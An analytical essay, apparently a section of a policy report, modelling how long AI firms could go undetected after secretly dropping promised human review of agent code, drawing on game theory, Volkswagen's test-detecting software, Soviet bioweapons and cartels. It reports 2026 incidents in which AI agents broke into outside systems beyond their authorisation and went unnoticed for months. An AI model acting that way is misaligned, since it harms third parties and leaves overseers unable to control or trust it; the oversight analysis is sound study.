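The strongest argument against the pessimistic conclusion is that a retaliating state can change a software setting as quickly as the defector did. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes this point about AI agreements between states. A state can suddenly break an agreement that relies on verification, but the other side can abandon its own restraint as soon as it detects the breach. The defector would therefore struggle to build a large lead.

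Human review fits this argument well. If Firm A cheats for three months and its agents work 20% faster without approvals, it gains about 18 extra days of work. Once the other firms switch off their own approvals, Firm A loses its speed advantage.

But matching the defector's speed does not remove the lead it already has. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that cheats for the whole lag L gains a lead of L(1 − g), where 1 is the top speed of development and g is the speed at which safety research advances. If g is one half, a six-month lag gives the firm a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. The other firm cannot close this gap, because both then race at the same top speed.

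Suppose the defector's lead raises its payoff after discovery from 1 to 2 a year. In the original formula with r = 1, the longest lag at which the threat of retaliation deters it falls from 8.3 months to 4.9. If the lead raises the payoff to 3, the defector is as well off after discovery as it was under the agreement, and the threat can't deter it however short the lag.

A lead of 18 days may be worth very little in an ordinary software market, but it could be worth a great deal if the firm uses it to build a model that speeds up its research, since the lead would then grow after the others had dropped their reviewers. Gan's results for equally capable countries depend on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. If a decisive lead takes six months of full-speed progress to build, the monitoring needed still costs more than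 the countries gain from cooperating. If it takes twelve months, the agreement can last for about a year.

A temporary lead isn't always decisive. In Gan's main example, a follower that secretly overtakes a leader during a three-year pause still reaches the final level of AI later than the leader, because the leader advances much faster once it restarts. The five firms don't have this protection if their resources are similar, and similar firms are the ones most likely to want an agreement.

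### Temporary and proportionate punishments

A trigger strategy does not have to end the agreement permanently. The firms could suspend human review for a few months after an alarm and then restore it, as the cartel members return to their agreed prices. False alarms would then do less damage, but a firm that cheated must still lose at least as much from the suspension as it gained by cheating.

Let S be the length of the suspension in years. With r = 1, the payoffs above and false alarms at a rate f:

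1. The firm gains d − c = 2 a year while it cheats for T years. Valued at the moment of discovery, this comes to 2A, where A = [e^((1+f)T) − 1] ÷ (1 + f).
2. The suspension costs it 2k ÷ (1 + fk), where k = 1 − e^(−S). Without false alarms the cost would be 2k, but the restraint that the firm loses is worth less if false alarms keep interrupting it.
3. The suspension therefore deters cheating if k ≥ A ÷ (1 − fA).

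The table gives the results for the five firms, with each causing a false alarm in 1% of months. The last column is for the case where nobody cheats.

| Detection lag | Shortest suspension that deters | Share of time with human review in force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 months | 94% |
| 2 months | 2.9 months | 87% |
| 3 months | 5.7 months | 78% |
| 4 months | 11 months | 64% |
| 5 months | 31 months | 39% |
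| Over 5.2 months | No suspension is long enough | – |

The firms lose little by forgiving one another if they detect cheating within a month or two. If detection takes five months, they would spend most of their time punishing one another for nothing. Shorter and milder suspensions after weaker evidence wouldn't necessarily help. In a passage quoted in *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), the economist David Pearce explains that punishing more often and less severely generally wastes more cooperation, because it distinguishes good behaviour from bad less accurately.

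Suspending human review also does damage that the model leaves out. Code that nobody read during those months stays in the next AI model, and engineers who have stopped reviewing may need months to relearn the code. The firms then have to restart review together, and each may want to see the others restart first.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, analyse this kind of hesitation. Each of two firms can stop developing more powerful AI, but its rival learns of this only after a random delay. If the news travels too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, although each would have stopped if it had known that the other would too. Fast enough news solves the problem, but a smaller increase in speed can make it worse when the firms are unsure whether their rival will ever stop, because each then loses less by waiting for the other to go first. It is hard for rivals to see that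 a firm has quietly put its reviewers back to work, so the five firms could easily get stuck waiting for one another.

Making the punishment fit the size of the violation fails when the evidence is noisy, even though it seems fairer. The smallest violations need the largest penalties because the others detect them so rarely. In the earlier case with r = 1 and q = 4, deterring a full defection requires that discovery reduce the firm's payoff by only 0.5 a year. Deterring a firm from taking a quarter of the gain requires a reduction of 2 a year, which is everything the firm gets from the agreement. For a defection of 5%, the reduction would have to be 10 a year, five times what the firm would lose if the agreement collapsed completely.

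A better first response to an alarm is closer inspection. Auditors could spend a month examining more of the firm's recent work before anyone retaliates. This would take up some staff time at an honest firm, and would shorten the lag if the firm is cheating. It works well when the alarm was due to chance, but less well when an honest firm has become careless about its reviews.

Stigler writes that a cartel that can detect price cuts only slowly should set its prices only a little above the competitive level, so that its members gain little by cheating. The five firms could likewise make a smaller promise, requiring human approval only for launching large training runs and changing safety tests, and leaving routine code to the agents. They would gain less speed by breaking it, and there would be fewer approvals to check. Humans would oversee less of the work, but the firms might be more likely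 to keep their promise. Stigler also notes that companies find it harder to collude when the right policy is unclear, and gives the direction of research as an example.

### Detection in time to respond

Paul Nitze's standard for arms control, known as *effective verification*, is that inspectors should catch significant violations in time for the other side to respond. According to Gan, a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, the treaty that reduced long-range nuclear weapons, distinguished three tasks: collecting information, judging whether cheating would matter strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

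By this standard, a firm that leaves 3% of its work unreviewed may not be worth catching. Its gain might be too small to change who wins, and the others could tolerate it as they tolerate some uncertainty about how hard their rivals work. Deterrence can also work when detection is far from certain. In Gan's main example, the follower needs twelve months to overtake the paused leader, and the leader can still respond if it discovers the cheating before then. A 32% chance of detection within that time is enough to make cheating unprofitable. With the five firms' payoffs, the figure would be 50%.

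Even if these odds are enough to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the payoffs, would succeed about two times out of three in Gan's example. To reduce that risk, the parties would have to pay for more monitoring than deterrence alone requires.

The time available to respond can also shrink as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later progresses faster. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it breaks out at the start, 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 months if it waits two. Inspectors who take ten months to detect a breakout would therefore discover one that began in the first month before the follower caught up, but not one that began a year later.

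Shorter windows need more monitoring, and the countries in Gan's model refuse to pay for enough of it after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last almost 32 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so the results can't be used to predict how long a real treaty would last. But the countries in the model only have to detect secret research on more capable AI systems, and detecting that human judgement is missing would probably cost more.

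Effective verification suits the five firms best if they mainly fear losing the race, because they then need to detect only a defection large enough to produce a lead that matters. The audit figures suggest that detecting one might take months instead of years. Effective verification suits the firms much less well if they fear what unread code could do, because a single unread change could be significant even if it saved the firm no time, and the other four firms can't repair the damage by dropping their own reviewers.

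## How long hidden departures have gone unnoticed

The longest lag the five firms could tolerate ranged from about four months in a fast race to seven years in a slow one. Those limits came from invented payoffs, but real cases show how long similar conduct has gone unnoticed. The closest cases involve a car maker, a state and several hundred groups of companies that broke rules on purpose, and two AI companies that were slow to learn what their own agents had done. None involves a company that secretly dropped human review after promising it to rivals.

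### Volkswagen's test mode

In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market. They found they couldn't meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides with a car that enough customers would want, so they wrote software to cheat the test. Official tests run the car on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds. When the software detected that sequence, it ran the emission controls in full. On the road it cut them back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* gives this account, drawing on the charges and the statement of facts in the criminal case.

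Firm A restored its approval step before each inspection. Volkswagen did much the same, except that its cars switched automatically. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, starting with model year 2009.

The people who knew about the software hid it from regulators, customers and the public. Some of them disagreed about the project at a meeting, but it went ahead. Around 2012, parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. They explained the software to two senior managers who, according to the indictment, encouraged them to keep hiding it. In 2014 the engineers made the software better at detecting tests by having it check the angle of the steering wheel.

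The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could run with low emissions, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the West Virginia University researchers who did the testing. The ICCT wasn't looking for fraud, but the study exposed the company. The researchers drove three diesel cars sold in America around California with portable measuring equipment. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* reports that one car covered nearly 4,000 kilometres. The researchers also tested two of the cars in a laboratory, which let them compare the results with those from the road.

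Arvind Thiruvengadam and his colleagues were puzzled by the gap between the two sets of results, and at first wondered whether Volkswagen had a special arrangement with the regulator. "We didn't point and say, 'Volkswagen has a defeat device,'" he told Autoblog (2015).

The results came out in spring 2014. For about a year and a half, Volkswagen gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) innocent technical explanations, while the agencies asked more detailed questions and tested cars themselves. The company admitted the cheating on 3 September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Detecting it therefore took more than six years, and for the last year and a half outsiders already had a measurement showing that something was plainly wrong.

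The admission was also incomplete, and regulators who had caught one violation still did not know how many others there were. In early November the EPA accused the company of cheating with its larger 3-litre engines in model years 2014 to 2016. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that Volkswagen officials then told the agency that every 3-litre diesel they had sold in America since 2009 contained such software.

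### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force since March 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then ran the world's largest biological weapons programme, much of it through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories with tens of thousands of employees. Of the cases here, this one is closest to the five firms' problem, because the Soviet Union and its rivals had made the same promise to each other.

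In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they could not easily disprove the explanation from abroad.

Ten years later, in October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, according to a presentation by CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. The Federation of American Scientists says he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

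President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in March 1992, and Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, defected that autumn with further details. The first defector from Biopreparat thus came after more than 14 years, and the admission after 17. The public waited longer still, since no newspaper identified Pasechnik until 1994. A defector who talks to one government leaves the others uninformed. Firm B faced the same difficulty when an engineer at Firm A confided in a friend there.

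Parts of the Soviet biological weapons program have stayed secret even after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* discusses a 900-page history whose writers still could not establish why the state wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them against.

### Price-fixing cartels

The previous section treated a cartel as companies trying to keep a promise to one another, but for the authorities the cartel itself is the hidden violation. The managers who agree on the prices know about it, while their customers see only the prices. Prosecutors have uncovered enough cartels for economists to estimate statistically how long cartels stay hidden, which nobody can do with one car maker or one weapons programme.

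Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, modeled cartels as starting and ending at random, and fitted the model to the durations of many cartels that the Department of Justice had prosecuted. They estimated that the chance of a federal indictment in a given year was "at most between 0.13 and 0.17". If the chance stays constant within that range, about half of all cartels are still undiscovered after four or five years, and the average time to discovery is between five and seven years.

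The estimate is old, based on cases from 1961 to 1988, and *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* notes that few others have attempted one. But it fits the rule of thumb in Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* that cartels last five to eight years on average, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing because cartels can also collapse without being caught. The Competition Policy International note also suggests that tougher enforcement since the early 1990s may have shortened cartels' lives.

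Levenstein and Suslow, in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, studied more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. Cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, presumably because their members had become less patient. This gives some support to the discount rate's role in the repeated-game model. Their other main result was that a stronger amnesty policy, under which a company that reports its own cartel can escape punishment, made no significant difference to how often cartels broke up. That is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to reward confessions.

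### What two AI companies learned late

In two incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorisation. The incidents show how late even the owner of a system may learn what it did unsupervised. Neither incident involved a broken promise to rivals, and neither company is known to have intended what its agents did.

On 18 June, US time, an internal OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review covering "billions" of agent runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address for public tips, and staff there noticed the message the next afternoon.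 OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to discover the breach and another 29 to tell the agency. Australia's prime minister said an inquiry would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company started looking on 23 July, after news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and had found all three incidents by the next day. Neither of the two victims it had reached had noticed the break-in. A later, much wider search raised the count to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four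 models*.

The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months, and finding it took two days once someone looked. Regular searches could therefore greatly shorten the delay when a violation leaves a distinctive trace, such as a connection to an outside network. A search of approval logs would find missing approvals just as quickly, but it wouldn't find approvals that were given carelessly.

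An owner's disclosure also isn't independent confirmation. By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents over an initial eight weeks. A rival that didn't trust Anthropic's account of what happened in April would have had to wait until about November.

### How the secrets came out

Insiders can report what no instrument measures. A former Cigna doctor could say that nobody opened the patients' files, and an engineer could say the same about her team's code. Pasechnik, one such insider, corrected the intelligence agencies' estimate by a factor of ten. But Volkswagen's engineers worked on their software for years and none of them exposed it, even after the disagreement at the start and the failing parts in 2012.

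The injured parties did very little to uncover these departures. Volkswagen's customers had cars that passed their emissions tests, and a cartel's customers can't see what the price would have been without it. Neither the Australian agency nor the organisations that Anthropic reached had detected the intrusions. Hugging Face did notice the attack on it, but an unread change to training code might harm the users of a later model, who would not know which change was responsible.

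The Soviet government blamed the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on tainted meat, and Volkswagen blamed its cars' high emissions on technical faults. People suspected otherwise but lacked proof, and both explanations held up for a long time because such things do happen. An AI firm would find it even easier to explain away a model's misbehavior, since models that people have reviewed carefully also misbehave.

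Outside measurement worked best against Volkswagen, because anyone could obtain one of the cars and measure its exhaust on an ordinary road. A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for software that cheats emissions tests, and the settlement required the company to test its cars in use with the same type of portable equipment that had revealed the cheating. The five firms could likewise have inspectors observe reviews on ordinary working days instead of announced ones, as an embedded evaluator might. But unread code produces no by-product like exhaust that an outsider can collect without the firm's permission.

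### Too fast or too many to be human

The firm's output might provide evidence instead. Kallenborn argues that sensors might identify an autonomous weapon by detecting that it responded faster than a person could. The number of drones could also be evidence, since people are unlikely to be able to control hundreds at once. Drones flying a pre-programmed route can look similar, so he suggests watching whether a large group adapts to unexpected events. If a captured drone has no means of receiving remote commands, it probably acted without human control.

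All this depends on a limit to what people can do. Code review has such a limit too, since nobody can read 5,000 lines in a minute. But outsiders rarely see how fast a firm approves its code. They see when it releases something, after months of work in which review was only one step.

Suppose Firm A releases a new model every 90 days on average, with a standard deviation of 30 days. It then drops human review and works 20% faster, so the average interval falls to 75 days. Its rivals know the old average and want the same error rates as in the audit calculation: no more than a 5% chance of accusing an honest firm and a 90% chance of catching a cheating one. The number of releases they need to observe is

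[(1.645 + 1.282) × 30 ÷ 15]² ≈ 34

At 75 days per release, rivals would need about seven years to learn that the firm had dropped review. If dropping review doubled the firm's speed, the interval between releases would fall by 45 days instead of 15, and rivals would know after four releases, within six months.

Even this assumes that nothing else changed. A firm may speed up because it bought more chips or had a good idea, and it may release a model early because a competitor did. Firm A can also hide a real gain by finishing a model early, using it to develop the next one, and releasing it to the public on the usual date. A drone's speed is harder to hide, because it is useful only if the drone reacts quickly in battle, where the enemy can observe it.

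A sudden jump in a firm's pace would still be a good reason to inspect it more closely. The road tests gave regulators a similar reason to keep questioning Volkswagen, though they didn't prove that the software existed. For this to work with an AI firm, inspectors would need the same power those regulators had to demand answers and run their own tests.

### Would these lags have been short enough?

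The table compares the real lags with the limits from the repeated-game model, using the same payoffs and no false alarms. The limit is 6.9 years if the firms expect the race to last ten years, 8.3 months if they expect it to last one year, and 4.2 months if they expect it to last six months. The cartel row uses the model's condition for random detection because the authorities catch cartels at random times.

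| Case | Lag | Ten-year race | One-year race | Six-month race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, first cars to admission | More than 6 years | Close to the limit | Too long | Too long |
| Soviet programme, treaty in force to first Biopreparat defector | More than 14 years | Too long | Too long | Too long |
| American cartels, 1961–88 | 5 to 7 years on average | Short enough | Too long | Too long |
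| OpenAI's agent, breach to notification | 12 weeks | Short enough | Short enough | Short enough |
| Anthropic's models, first breach to disclosure | 3 to 4 months | Short enough | Short enough | Short enough |

Detecting hidden departures as quickly as American enforcers detect cartels would deter the five firms only if they expected the race to last at least five to seven years. With the false alarms assumed earlier, it would not deter them even in a ten-year race. The delay between suspicion and proof can by itself be too long for deterrence. Volkswagen kept regulators uncertain for a year and a half after the road tests were published, about twice the limit for a one-year race.

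The 2026 incidents look much better, but both companies searched their own records and reported what they found. A firm that had dropped its reviewers on purpose would know from the first day and would not want to tell anyone. These lags are probably closer to the time an honest firm needs to notice its own drift than to the time rivals would need to detect deliberate cheating.

The only punishment in the model is losing the agreement, but a large enough fine could make up for slow detection. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties on top of earlier settlements worth more than $15 billion. The risk of such large sums did not deter its engineers and managers, perhaps because they never expected to pay.

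### Secrets that nobody found, and people who talk

Any list of exposed violations leaves out those that never came to light, which makes detection look faster than it is. Bryant and Eckard could use only cartels that prosecutors had caught, so their estimate of the chance of detection is an upper bound. Choosing famous cases has the opposite effect. Volkswagen and the Soviet programme became famous partly because they went on for so long, and a car maker reported by colleagues after a month would be unlikely to appear in this comparison. With so few cases, there is no way to tell which bias is larger.

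AI companies may also be worse at keeping secrets than car makers or states. More than 1,100 of their employees had signed the open letter on pacing AI development by the time the press first reported it in July 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests*. People who will publicly ask a government to restrain their industry might well report an employer that secretly stopped reviewing its code.

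It would not take many insiders to expose a hidden departure. If 50 engineers at Firm A know that nobody reads the changes, and each has a 2% chance per year of telling outsiders convincingly, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. That is just enough to deter cheating in a one-year race. The chance per person was much lower at Biopreparat, where Soviet scientists could not simply resign and call a journalist. Biopreparat's staff included at least 1,000 experts on deadly pathogens, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the first defector emerged after more than 14 years. That works out to roughly one chance in 15,000 per expert per year.

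The 2% is a guess, and the letter is weak support for it. Signing a petition with a thousand colleagues is much safer than revealing an employer's secrets alone, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI. Partial cheating also reduces the number of people who know. If Firm A drops review in only one five-person team, the yearly chance of a leak falls to about 10%, although that team may handle the changes that hold up everyone else's work.

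An engineer must also believe there is something to report. Volkswagen's engineers knew their software existed to cheat a test. But if an engineer's reviews get shorter every month because the agents write more and her deadlines haven't moved, she may never think her firm has broken a promise.
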